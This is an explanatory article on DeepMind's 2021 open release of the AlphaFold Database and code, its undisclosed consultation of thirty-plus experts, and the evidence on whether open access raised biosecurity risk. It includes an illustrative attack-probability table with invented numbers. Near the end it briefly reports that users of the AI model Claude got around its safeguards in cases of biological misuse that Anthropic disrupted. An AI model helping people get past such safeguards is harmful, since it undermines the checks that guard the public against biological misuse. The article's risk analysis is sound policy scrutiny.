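# DeepMind's 2021 AlphaFold Database Launch and Its Expert Consultation on the Risks of Open Release

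## What DeepMind and EMBL-EBI released in July 2021

The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database (the AlphaFold Database) is a free online collection of protein shapes predicted by an AI system, AlphaFold 2 (usually called AlphaFold). DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, opened the database on 22 July 2021 with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a public institution near Cambridge that hosts biological data. It launched with about 350,000 structures. A week earlier, DeepMind had published AlphaFold itself so that anyone with a suitable computer could predict more structures.

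Knowing the shapes of proteins helps people develop medicines, but in principle it could also help someone make a toxin or a more dangerous virus. TIME reported in July 2022 that DeepMind had consulted more than 30 experts in bioethics and security before it made the database public. Judging the decision to publish requires knowing what DeepMind released, because the release had several parts that don't all let people do the same things.

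### Protein structure and the CASP14 result

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds in the human body. DNA determines their order. The chain folds, and its shape largely determines what the protein does. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein's surface, so a chemist who knows the protein's shape can see where a drug could bind.

Finding that shape by experiment is slow. In X-ray crystallography, long the standard method, researchers produce the protein in quantity, purify it, get millions of copies to form a crystal, fire X-rays at the crystal and work out the structure from how the rays scatter. Any step can fail, and proteins in cell membranes are especially difficult. Kahn (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, cited an estimate from University of Toronto researchers of about 12 months and $120,000 per structure. By then, laboratories had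 mapped fewer than 200,000 of the more than 200 million known proteins.

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind's 2020 announcement, *AlphaFold*, repeated a 1969 estimate that a typical protein could take 10^300 shapes, which is far too many to try one by one. AlphaFold instead gathers the sequences of related proteins, because two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein. One stage of the network uses these patterns to estimate which amino acids sit close to each other, and the next stage places each of them in space. DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental results. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) found in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that accuracy falls substantially when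 the program has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

The evidence that AlphaFold worked came from CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, a blind test held every two years since 1994. Teams predict the structures of around 100 proteins from their sequences before the structures are published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with laboratory results. In the 14th round, in 2020, AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best entry (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). According to CASP's press release, *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), AlphaFold matched laboratory accuracy on about two thirds of the targets. These targets were single proteins or parts of them. Predicting the structures of complexes,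 in which several proteins lock together, remained an unsolved problem.

### Papers, code, weights and database

Jumper and colleagues published their method in Nature on 15 July 2021, and DeepMind posted the source code and the model weights, the learned numbers the code needs to make predictions. The database followed on 22 July, alongside a second Nature paper, on human proteins. People who didn't want to install software could also use a Colab notebook, a web page where a user pastes in a sequence and runs a slightly simplified AlphaFold on Google's machines.

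| Part | Available | What it gave the user | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods paper | 15 July | The design of the network and how DeepMind trained it | Free to read |
| Source code | 15 July | The program | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed |
| Model weights | 15 July | The ability to run the program on any sequence | Non-commercial (CC BY-NC 4.0) in 2021, then any use with credit (CC BY 4.0) |
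| Colab notebook | By 22 July | Predictions through a web browser | Notebook under Apache 2.0; its outputs followed the weights' licence |
| AlphaFold Database | 22 July | About 350,000 finished predictions | CC BY 4.0, academic and commercial use |

The license terms for the weights changed, and early descriptions of them don't quite agree. Jumper and colleagues wrote that the code and weights were both available under "an open-source license". But the documentation for AlphaFold version 2.1.0, whose weights file is dated 27 October 2021, limits the weights to non-commercial use. An edit log on the Institut Pasteur's code server (Alvarez, *Merge branch 'deepmind:main' into main*) preserves this documentation. The July terms were probably also non-commercial. The project's change log, Google DeepMind's *Releases*, then lists a switch to CC BY 4.0, with no change to the weights themselves.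 The new download in Alvarez's log is dated 19 January 2022.

The license terms did not prevent anyone from downloading the weights, which were at a public web address. The non-commercial clause would have mattered to a drug company's lawyers, but not to a person planning harm.

The database covered the human proteome (the full set of human proteins) and 20 other organisms. EMBL-EBI's *DeepMind and EMBL release the most complete database of predicted 3D structures* (2021) lists among them the gut bacterium E. coli, the fruit fly, the mouse, the zebrafish, the malaria parasite and the tuberculosis bacterium. The last two kill many people and are obvious targets for new drugs, so any screening DeepMind may have applied did not exclude every human pathogen. DeepMind also could not take the files back later, because users could download a whole species at once, and the human set was about 50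 gigabytes, small enough for a flash drive.

The database spared its users the computing time and skill needed to make the predictions themselves. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that the human predictions alone would have taken a single graphics processor 930 days. DeepMind spread the work over many machines. The code and weights had a wider reach than the database because they accept sequences that do not exist in nature. For this reason, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, expected the code to be most useful to designers of synthetic proteins. A risk assessment that looked only at the 350,000 finished structures would therefore have missed the more general capability, which was already public.

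### How a biologist reads a prediction

AlphaFold provides two estimates of how reliable each predicted structure is. The first, pLDDT (predicted local distance difference test), scores each amino acid from 0 to 100. Above 70, the backbone is generally right. Above 90, the side chains, the small groups that stick out from the backbone, are mostly oriented correctly as well. Biologists should not interpret regions scoring below 50 as structures, though a score that low may be a sign that the region has no fixed shape.

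The second measure, predicted aligned error, deals with how the parts of a protein sit relative to each other. For two amino acids, x and y, it is AlphaFold's estimate of how far x would be from its true position if the predicted and true structures were aligned at y.

Suppose a biologist wants to find a drug that fits a pocket in a protein with two compact domains joined by a loose linker. If the pocket lies inside one domain, a pLDDT above 90 around it is good enough to start work. If it lies between the domains, the same score is not enough, because each domain may be correct while the angle between them is a guess. The biologist then checks the predicted aligned error for pairs of residues with one in each domain, and trusts the arrangement only if the error is consistently low. *Enabling high-accuracy protein structure prediction at the proteome scale* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues,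 2021), DeepMind's technical blog for the launch, shows the difference with two real proteins. Both have confidently predicted domains, but only the second (catalogue number Q5VSL9) also has a confident prediction of the domains' relative position.

The database had a prediction for 98.5% of human proteins. Predictions were confident (a score above 70) for about 58% of residues, the single amino acids in a protein chain, and very confident (above 90) for about 36%. Experiments had covered 17% of residues. Fortune's report on the launch gave the 58% and 36% as shares of proteins, which made the coverage look better than it was. Only 43.8% of human proteins had a confident prediction along at least three quarters of their length. Some of the remaining residues may have no stable structure to find, since one earlier estimate placed between 37% and 50% of human residues in disordered regions.

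### The interface DeepMind did not build

DeepMind initially considered an interface where researchers would submit the sequences that interested them and get structures back, Hassabis told Fortune (Kahn, 2021, *In giant leap for biology, DeepMind's A.I. reveals secret building blocks*). The company then decided it would have the broadest impact by running vast numbers of sequences itself and publishing all the predictions. This was possible because engineers had made AlphaFold about 16 times faster since CASP14. The first 350,000 predictions took around 48 hours.

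An interface would have been a form of managed access, in which people use a model under conditions its owner sets. DeepMind could have recorded every sequence users submitted, or refused some. Hassabis gave reach and computing time as his reasons for dropping the idea, and Kahn's account does not mention security as a reason for or against it. An interface would have given DeepMind very little control once the code and weights were on the internet.

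It would have controlled even less because DeepMind had a rival. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) published RoseTTAFold in Science on 15 July, the same day as the AlphaFold paper, in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. Their group at the University of Washington had already put the tool online. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold* (2021), it could compute a structure in as little as ten minutes on one gaming computer, and users had sent more than 4,500 proteins to its public server within a month. RosettaCommons licensed the code for any use and the weights for non-commercial use, much as DeepMind did.

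This bears on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. In mid-July 2021 a person without AlphaFold could have used a free tool that performed nearly as well. This is a good argument that publishing AlphaFold's code added little risk, but it is weakened by DeepMind's own part in the tool's existence. The Washington team worked from ideas in DeepMind's CASP presentation, and was prompted partly by how little DeepMind disclosed afterwards. In Portside's *Deep Mind's AI for Protein Structure Is Coming to the Masses*, a reprint of Ewen Callaway's news story for Nature, Baek and the group's leader, David Baker, describe setting out to replicate the result because of that lack of detail.

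### The launch post

Hassabis (2022) announced the database in a triumphant post on DeepMind's website, *Putting the power of AlphaFold into the world's hands*. He called the work "the most significant contribution AI has made to advancing scientific knowledge to date" and promised high-quality predictions for "every single protein in the human body". The second claim goes too far, given the 58% figure. The post omits the confidence figures, which are in the papers and the technical blog.

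Its examples of benefits came from groups that already had early access. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative was using AlphaFold to search for treatments for diseases of the poor, and a centre at the University of Portsmouth was using it to engineer enzymes that break down plastic. A team in Colorado was studying antibiotic resistance, and one in San Francisco was studying the biology of SARS-CoV-2. The last two projects involved dangerous microbes, but Hassabis presented them purely as benefits.

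Hassabis also reminded readers that "At CASP, we pledged to share our methods and provide broad access". DeepMind had been more guarded in its written announcement of November 2020, saying it was "exploring how best to provide broader access". But Callaway reported that the company had promised at the conference to publish a fuller paper and make the software available to researchers. By December 2020, then, DeepMind had committed to some kind of release, but its form remained open.

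The post, the technical blog and the EMBL-EBI announcement do not mention biosecurity (protection against serious biological harm, whether natural, accidental or deliberate) or a consultation with experts. In the EMBL-EBI announcement, Edith Heard, the director general of EMBL-EBI's parent organisation, made a fairness argument for openness, saying that AlphaFold had learned from public data and so its predictions ought to be public. The licence page, AlphaFold Protein Structure Database's *License and Disclaimer* (2021), urges caution, but about relying on predictions that may be wrong.

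Neither Kahn nor Callaway mentioned misuse, and neither did The Verge's *DeepMind creates ‘transformative’ map of human proteins drawn by artificial intelligence*, in which Hassabis summed up the terms as "Anyone can use it for anything", provided they give credit. The closest the coverage comes to describing outside advice is Hassabis's remark to reporters that DeepMind had worked with "many, many beta partners" to learn what would be useful to biologists.

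DeepMind's site now dates the post 22 July 2022 and includes a line at the top about that month's expansion of the database, so somebody edited the page after the launch. The body still dates the AlphaFold paper to "last week", which fits 2021, but an edit could in theory have removed a passage on risk. It probably didn't, since the technical blog, which still carries its 2021 date, has no such passage either. Companies leave plenty out of their announcements, so the omission is weak evidence that no consultation took place. But nobody reading these documents in July 2021 could have learned from them that DeepMind had asked anyone about the risks.

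## What is known about the consultation with more than thirty experts

DeepMind first described the consultation publicly a year after the launch, when it expanded the database from about a million structures to more than 200 million. Hassabis discussed the experts' advice at a press briefing on 26 July 2022, which TIME covered in *Google’s AI Lab, DeepMind, Offers ‘Gift to Humanity’ with Protein Structure Solution*. *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (Hassabis, 2022), published two days later, describes the consultation in one sentence. *How our principles helped define AlphaFold’s release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), published on 14 September, gives the fullest account. Hassabis (2024) mentioned the consultation again in the slides for his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*.

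| Date and source | Whom DeepMind consulted | Purpose or result |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2022, briefing (TIME) | More than 30 experts in bioethics and security | An assessment "came back" finding that the benefits "far outweigh any risks" |
| 28 July 2022, post (Hassabis) | More than 30 experts in biology research, security, ethics and safety | To understand how to share AlphaFold with the most benefit and the least risk |
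| 14 September 2022, post (Kavukcuoglu and colleagues) | Over 30 "field leaders" in biology research, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights "and more" | To get advice on opportunities and risks in areas where DeepMind lacked expertise |
| 8 December 2024, slides (Hassabis) | "30+ biosecurity & bioethics experts" | "to ensure the benefits outweighed any risks" |

The two DeepMind posts of 2022 and the Nobel slide give the same number of experts but describe them differently. In both posts, the 30 include biologists, and the September post also mentions specialists in human rights. The slide describes all 30 as experts in biosecurity or bioethics. Someone who saw only the slide would think that 30 people with relevant training had looked at the danger of misuse, but the true number could be 25 or five.

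The accounts also differ on whether the experts were asked how to share the database or whether to share it, and neither kind of consultation can "ensure" that benefits outweigh risks. The dates don't really suggest that the story grew in the retelling, because Hassabis gave a strong version and a modest one in the same week of July 2022. The strong versions come from a press briefing and a lecture slide, where people tend to simplify.

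It is also unclear which release Hassabis meant at the briefing. He was announcing the 200 million structures, and he said the benefits outweighed the risks for "this release". But in his post two days later, he wrote that the consultation came before the release of AlphaFold, so in 2021 at the latest. Nobody at DeepMind has described a separate consultation for the expansion.

### What the experts advised

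According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, DeepMind's staff began considering the possible consequences while preparing for CASP14 in 2020 and found that many of the questions lay outside their expertise. The post groups the advice they then received under three themes: harm, confidence measures and fairness between fields.

DeepMind "started with a cautious mindset" about harm. It worried about accidents and deliberate misuse, and about how AlphaFold might combine with other technologies, including ones that did not exist yet. The experts eased its concerns by persuading it that AlphaFold would do little to help anyone hurt people with proteins, because many practical barriers would remain. Many of the experts also pressed for free access for everyone. DeepMind then published the code and the predictions for anyone to use.

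Kavukcuoglu and colleagues don't list the practical barriers, but they can easily be inferred. A predicted structure is a computer file. Someone who wanted to hurt people with a protein would still have to choose a harmful one, produce it, keep it stable and get it into their victims' bodies, and AlphaFold helps with little of that. Whether the argument has held up depends on what people have done with AlphaFold since. The experts added the condition that future advances would need their own careful evaluation. That condition is hard to reconcile with an irreversible release, because if a later tool made AlphaFold's predictions more dangerous, DeepMind could not take back AlphaFold, even though the later tool's developers could withhold their tool.

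The advice about confidence measures had the clearest effect. DeepMind had considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence, but the experts persuaded it to include them. Omitting them could have deprived users of a lot of useful data, since about 42% of the residues in human proteins score below 70 for confidence. Low scores are also a useful sign of disorder, and Jumper told Kahn that this could keep drug developers from wasting time on disordered proteins. Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool, also of DeepMind, said that even moderate-confidence predictions had helped laboratories work out structures they had been unable to solve for years.

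So DeepMind kept the weak predictions and labelled them. The database colours every residue by its confidence band, and the designers took colour-blind users into account. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety* (2023) gives this as its example when it describes the consultation. TNW had interviewed Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, who co-wrote the September post, so the article is not independent confirmation.

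Keeping and labelling these predictions was a good decision, but it has very little to do with biosecurity. It protects a chemist from spending a year on a binding pocket that doesn't exist. If it affects deliberate misuse at all, it makes the database slightly more useful to everyone, including people with bad intentions.

The third theme was fairness. The experts feared that AlphaFold would widen the gap between rich and poor fields of research, and they urged DeepMind to offer hands-on help to groups working on neglected diseases. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues cite the partnership with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative as a result. Kahn reports that the initiative's researchers had a molecule that killed the parasite behind leishmaniasis, but could not get an image of the protein they thought it attacked. AlphaFold gave them a structure, and they could start a new drug project from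 it. Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues (2023) record in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* that the database team also added organisms from the World Health Organization's priority lists in January 2022.

It is unclear how much of this the experts caused. The initiative was already testing AlphaFold before the launch, and the first release covered parasites that cause leishmaniasis and Chagas disease, the two diseases the initiative was working on with DeepMind. DeepMind may have had the idea first, and the experts may have then agreed with it. The advice also conflicted with any caution about pathogens, because helping people who study neglected infections means publishing the proteins of the microbes that cause them. DeepMind does not mention any discussion of this conflict in its accounts.

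### The Institutional Review Committee

The experts' role was advisory. Inside DeepMind, staff took the plan to the Institutional Review Committee, which meets every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the committee's rotating membership includes machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety and security experts, engineers and policy professionals. Members can suggest ways to increase a project's benefits, recommend that DeepMind change or slow a line of research, and point out where a project needs outside advice.

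The committee "endorsed a set of AlphaFold releases" on the basis of the experts' input. These were the two Nature papers with open source code, the database, the confidence labels and the partnerships with underfunded fields. TIME's report links the consultation only to the release of the database, but the committee's endorsement also covered the code, which was the more powerful release. The list doesn't mention the model weights separately, although people needed them to run the program.

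It is hard to tell from the list what the committee was considering in 2021, because Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote it more than a year later and included things that DeepMind added after the first release, such as the Colab notebook and the 200 million structures. They don't give the date of the endorsement, explain whether the committee could have blocked the release or only advised against it, or describe any option that it turned down. The committee's members work for the company whose biggest scientific success they were reviewing. An internal committee can still do good work, and one that meets every fortnight will know a project far better than an outsider who gives a single interview.

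### Viral proteins

The only claim from anyone at DeepMind that the consultation led the company to hold something back came from Hassabis. He told TIME that the risk assessment had led DeepMind to change a few things, and that it had been "careful" with the structures of viral proteins. A spokesperson later corrected this, saying that DeepMind had left viral proteins out for technical reasons and that the experts' consensus was that AlphaFold would not meaningfully lower the barrier to causing harm. Hassabis may have confused two separate things, or DeepMind may have had more than one reason and the spokesperson gave only one.

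*AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* (Varadi, Anyango and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 sets of proteins in the first release, none of them from a virus. In November 2023, Varadi and colleagues still listed viral proteins among the sequences that the database did not cover, along with proteins that were too short or too long or that contained unusual amino acids. They wrote that these limits were "under discussion" and gave no reason for them.

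There are decent technical reasons for leaving viruses until later. Many viruses make one very long protein and then cut it into working pieces, so the catalogued sequence may not be the one that folds. *Viro3D* (2025), a University of Glasgow study that predicted structures for human and animal viruses, had to replace the longest chains with their pieces, which raised the number of records from 71,274 to 85,162. Lytras, Ghafari and Grove (2026) explain in *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses in the Era of AI* that viruses also mutate quickly, and that AlphaFold often finds too few related sequences to compare.

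The job was still possible despite these obstacles. Lytras and colleagues also report that AlphaFold performs well on viral proteins, including some with new kinds of fold. DeepMind had published predictions for many proteins linked to SARS-CoV-2 before the launch, and when human proteins were too long, the database team split them into fragments. The technical obstacles explain a delay well, but they explain less well why the database had no viral section for more than four years.

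Even if the exclusion of viral proteins had been a safety measure, it would have slowed people down but hardly stopped anyone with the skill to do dangerous work on a virus in a laboratory. Someone who wanted the structure of a viral surface protein in late July 2021 would have found nothing in the database, but they could have copied the sequence from a public archive and pasted it into the Colab notebook to compute the structure. Varadi and colleagues note that looking up a structure takes seconds, while computing one can take hours, and that scientific software puts off people who aren't used to it.

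The exclusion of viral proteins was also incomplete. According to *Birth of protein folds and functions in the virome* (2024), the full database contained many that its source catalogue had wrongly labelled as non-viral.

It did hold up virologists, who need thousands of structures at once to compare whole families of viruses. They made their own with public tools. *Birth of protein folds and functions in the virome* drew on 67,715 viral structures, and *BFVD* (2024), short for Big Fantastic Virus Database, had about 350,000. By June 2026, Lytras and colleagues had counted eight large collections with about 4.4 million predictions in total.

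EMBL-EBI has since closed the gap by adding over 350,000 viral predictions from BFVD and over 85,000 from Viro3D, as it announced in *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*. The announcement is undated, but MRC-University of Glasgow Centre for Virus Research's *CVR’s Viro3D dataset integrated into the European Bioinformatics Institute & Google DeepMind* (2026) appeared on 25 February, and *Molecular Virology X Artificial Intelligence*, the website of Grove Lab, the group behind Viro3D, also dates the addition to that month. EMBL-EBI probably added BFVD at about the same time, since it presents both as part of the first batch of outside datasets. To qualify, a dataset must use AlphaFold 2 and have a strong scientific justification. EMBL-EBI does not mention a biosecurity review, and it describes the missing structures as a gap in knowledge rather than as a precaution.

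This makes the spokesperson's version more likely but doesn't settle the matter. If DeepMind had left viruses out on the advice of biosecurity experts, someone should have explained why the advice no longer applied. But by 2026 anyone could download the same structures elsewhere, so a precaution would have lost its purpose and might have lapsed without comment. Whatever Hassabis had in mind, it wasn't a lasting rule. *Systematic exploration of predicted quaternary structures within pandemic-relevant viral proteomes* (Han, Narain and colleagues, October 2026) presents confident predictions of about 8,000 pairs of viral proteins bound together, from viruses relevant to human health. Its co-authors include Oleg Kovalevskiy and Agata Laydon, who were at Google DeepMind when they worked on the 2023 database paper.

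### Whether the experts could have stopped the release

DeepMind has not published the dates of its conversations with the experts, so it is unclear whether their advice could have shaped its promise of broad access, which it made at the CASP conference at the end of 2020. If the conversations took place in the spring of 2021, DeepMind had already made that promise publicly, and acting on a unanimous warning against release would have meant breaking it.

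The questions DeepMind says it asked suggest that it assumed it would release AlphaFold in some form. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that the team wondered how it could share its progress "in a responsible way", and in July 2022 Hassabis described advice on how to share the benefits. Neither post mentions the option of keeping AlphaFold private.

The form of the release was still an important decision, arguably the most important one for safety. DeepMind could have kept its promise by running AlphaFold for people on a server and keeping the weights private. It considered something similar, the interface it later dropped, but no account connects the experts with that choice. DeepMind does report that the experts moved it from caution towards openness. So the consultation may have changed the form of the release considerably, but the only restriction anyone has attributed to it is the one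 on viral proteins, which the spokesperson took back.

### How much weight the experts' judgement can bear

DeepMind's accounts do not name any of the experts or explain how they were chosen, how many came from each field, how the questions were worded or whether anyone was paid. Hassabis's remark that the assessment "came back" sounds like a reference to a written report, but DeepMind has not published one. It has not reported any dissent either. The spokesperson described a consensus on risk, while according to the September post "many experts" argued for free access, so some may not have.

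The most serious gap is probably the missing breakdown by field. What DeepMind has published doesn't show whether most of the experts were biologists or biosecurity specialists. Biologists wanted to use AlphaFold, so they had a reason to favour free access, and most of them have no special knowledge of how people make weapons. The experts' agreement that the risk was low would be fairly strong evidence if 25 of them were biosecurity specialists, but would show little more than enthusiasm among future users if 25 were biologists.

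It is reasonable to believe that the conversations took place and that DeepMind listened. As Kahn pointed out at the time, DeepMind gave up a lot of potential revenue by giving AlphaFold away, so it was not looking for permission to sell something. The story about low-confidence predictions is also specific and a little unflattering, since outsiders had to correct DeepMind's plan, and people don't usually invent such details. It is harder to know how good the advice on risk was.

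Expert judgement was also close to the only evidence available. There was no record of how often people misused a protein structure predictor as accurate as AlphaFold, because no earlier predictor had been as accurate. People who have spent years trying to get proteins to work in a laboratory know where such projects fail, and most of that knowledge isn't written down. Their judgement is less reliable when they predict what other tools will exist in five years.

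Structured methods try to get more information from the same experts. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a fixed set of questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The organisers can publish the questions and the spread of answers without names, so readers can see whether 30 people agreed or whether 20 were relaxed and ten were alarmed. DeepMind could have asked each expert how much publishing AlphaFold's code would raise the chance of a serious attack, and then asked the same about a server with screening, but nothing it has published suggests that it did.

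Other expert reviews have made more information public without using a formal method of this kind. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes a 2025 US National Academies study of AI and biosecurity that the Department of Defense requested. The study's co-chair, Lynda Stuart, is named, and others can criticise the assessment in its 110-page report.

There are good reasons to consult experts privately and without a Delphi panel, as DeepMind did. An expert who thinks of a new way to misuse AlphaFold should not put it in a public report. People also talk more freely in private, especially if they work for governments or might want to criticise the company consulting them. DeepMind was also discussing a system whose details it had not yet published. A Delphi panel can make guesses look like measurements by averaging 30 people's hunches about an event that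 has never happened.

These are reasons to keep names and attack scenarios private, but they don't explain why DeepMind has not released the dates, the general questions, the number of experts per field or whether anyone objected. The company can publish its reasoning, as it did for AlphaFold 3 in 2024. It consulted more than 50 experts for that release, according to Fortune (2024), and explained how it had reached its conclusion on risk in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024).

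## Evidence on whether open access made harm easier

According to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, the experts did not expect AlphaFold to make it "meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins". They thought too many practical barriers would remain, but that later advances would need a fresh evaluation. Their conclusion is about marginal risk, so someone who considers protein weapons very dangerous could still agree with it if they thought AlphaFold made little difference to anyone's chance of building one.

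### The argument, premise by premise

DeepMind has published the conclusion and one reason for it, so readers have to fill in the rest of the argument themselves. It probably goes like this:

1. Hurting people with a protein takes several steps, and an attacker has to succeed at all of them.
2. A predicted structure helps with only a few of those steps.
3. The other steps are hard, and AlphaFold does not make them easier.
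4. So publishing AlphaFold raises the chance of a successful attack only slightly.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of steps from a bad intention to the release of a harmful agent. It recommends assessing the whole chain rather than a model's biological abilities alone.

There is decent evidence that AlphaFold's technical limits make it less useful for causing harm. Peppin and colleagues cite several studies in which its structures worked less well than experimental ones as targets for the docking software that drug developers use. AlphaFold also doesn't account for acidity, temperature or the other molecules that a protein binds. But this evidence doesn't rule out misuse. DeepMind says, with good reason, that AlphaFold speeds up drug discovery, and a tool that helps chemists make medicines might also help someone make a poison.

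The answer has to come from the third premise. A drug company already has the laboratories, staff and money for the other steps, so a missing structure may be its only obstacle. Most would-be attackers lack nearly everything else. This argument is stronger for an amateur than for a government weapons programme, which has a lot in common with a drug company. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that states may gain relatively less from AI because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement in a state's abilities could matter more. DeepMind has not said which kind of attacker the experts had in mind.

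The argument is stronger if it includes substitutes such as RoseTTAFold, although neither DeepMind nor TIME reports that the experts mentioned any. There are now many more substitutes. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), lists Boltz-2 as a widely used open tool for structure prediction. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open atlas of structures from another program, ESMFold2. Withdrawing AlphaFold now would barely hinder an attacker. But every developer can make this argument by citing other developers' tools. In 2024, Google DeepMind concluded that AlphaFold 3 added no material risk beyond other available structure predictors, which included its own AlphaFold 2.

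The second premise also covers only direct use. Google DeepMind says, correctly, that AlphaFold is not a biological design tool, but acknowledges that it shares an "intellectual lineage" with such tools and has supported progress in that field. So the open release could have added to the risk through tools that other people built later, even if no attacker ever ran AlphaFold. It is hard to say how much of that progress needed the code and weights rather than just the published method.

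### Many defenders and few attackers

Ewan Birney, then the director of EMBL-EBI, made a different argument at the July 2022 briefing that TIME covered. He said that even if AlphaFold helped someone design a dangerous compound, the rest of the scientific community could use it to design antidotes and vaccines, and that the dangerous users were "likely to be a very small handful". This argument doesn't depend on practical barriers to misuse. He also thought that letting anybody find a protein's shape was far less risky than letting anybody use a drug discovery algorithm, which can propose new molecules.

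Legitimate users far outnumber potential attackers, which favours openness, but the number of attackers is a poor guide to how much damage they could do. One competent attacker might hurt a great many people, while defenders need trials and factories before a vaccine design protects anyone. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials to make a harmful agent, though presumably almost none of them want to.

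Birney's argument is stronger for natural disease, where open access helps the people fighting it and there is no attacker to benefit. Google DeepMind points out that pandemics have caused most biosecurity harm in history, while deliberate attacks have been extremely rare since the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. That record supports Birney's view, though it may not persuade someone who worries mainly about a single unprecedented attack.

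### How a sound judgement can expire

The invented numbers below illustrate the experts' warning about future advances and describe no real weapon. Suppose an attack has three steps, and each step's chance of success assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

| Situation | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Chance that all three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
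| After the release | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0045 |
| Step 2 gets easier, without the release | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Step 2 gets easier, with the release | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |

A new tool raises the chance of passing the first step from 0.8 to 0.9. The overall chance of success rises by 0.0005, or five extra successes in 10,000 attempts, and an adviser could reasonably say that this isn't meaningful. Years later, someone else's invention raises the chance of passing the second step from 0.1 to 0.5. The first tool, though unchanged, now adds 0.0025, five times as much as before.

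The first tool multiplies the danger by 1.125 in both cases, so it adds more when the danger is already greater. Most of the increase comes from the second invention, which would deserve closer scrutiny. But if the first tool's developers have published its model weights, they can no longer remove the danger it adds.

The example also assumes that the tool helps with a step that was already easy. Adding the same 0.1 to the third step instead would have tripled the total to 0.012. The experts' judgement therefore depends heavily on AlphaFold not helping with the hardest steps. The example holds the number of attempts fixed too, although a tool that makes the whole project look feasible might persuade more people to try.

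It is disputed whether the practical barriers have fallen since 2021. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven AI agents in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026) and found that they could begin to operate specialist biological software, which might reduce the expertise a user needs. So the computer work is getting easier faster than the laboratory work, which is probably what the experts meant by practical barriers. That is reassuring, but language models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the laboratory result may already be out of date.

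Barriers to misuse can also increase. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a White House policy of 5 November 2026 that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who check both the customer and the order. Researchers have found that some existing screening can miss AI-designed sequences, and developers have been working on better methods.

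### What anyone has reported since the release

In September 2022, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they were "not aware of any misuse or harm related to AlphaFold" and would keep paying close attention. In May 2024, Google DeepMind wrote that it knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, biological design models to cause harm, but these are a different class of tool from AlphaFold. *Our approach to bioresilience*, which Google DeepMind published in July 2026 with Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, describes work to prevent misuse but gives no update on whether anyone has misused AlphaFold. The omission is not very suspicious, since the post is short and about partnerships. It is less clear who is now keeping the 2022 promise, because Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* reported the team's end in August 2026. Another team may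 well have taken over the monitoring.

But no team could monitor much, because people who download the weights run them on their own computers, and DeepMind can't see which sequences they enter. It would probably hear of misuse only if the police investigated an attack, a colleague reported it or the attacker talked. DeepMind could truthfully have written the same sentence in 2022 even if somebody had tried to misuse AlphaFold and failed.

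Companies that host their models can see much more of how they are used than developers whose tools are downloaded. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations by users of its language model, Claude, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cases of biological misuse. According to the Congressional Research Service, the people involved got around safeguards but were "working scientists", and Anthropic did not assert that they intended harm. David Stiefel, in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, is encouraged that Anthropic caught them. As far as these accounts show, none of the cases involved AlphaFold. But they suggest that developers who can monitor use find ambiguous cases, so the lack of reports about downloaded tools is probably due in part to nobody being able to monitor them.

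The lack of reported misuse is stronger evidence if misuse was likely to become public. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone initially estimates a 10% chance that a person has misused AlphaFold. If nine out of ten such cases would become public, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 1%. If only one in five would, the estimate should fall to about 8%. The lack of reports is good evidence that nobody has used AlphaFold in a large, successful attack, because such an attack would be hard to miss, although investigators might not learn which software the attacker had used. It is poor evidence about failed or secret attempts, since a failed attempt in a private laboratory could easily go unnoticed.

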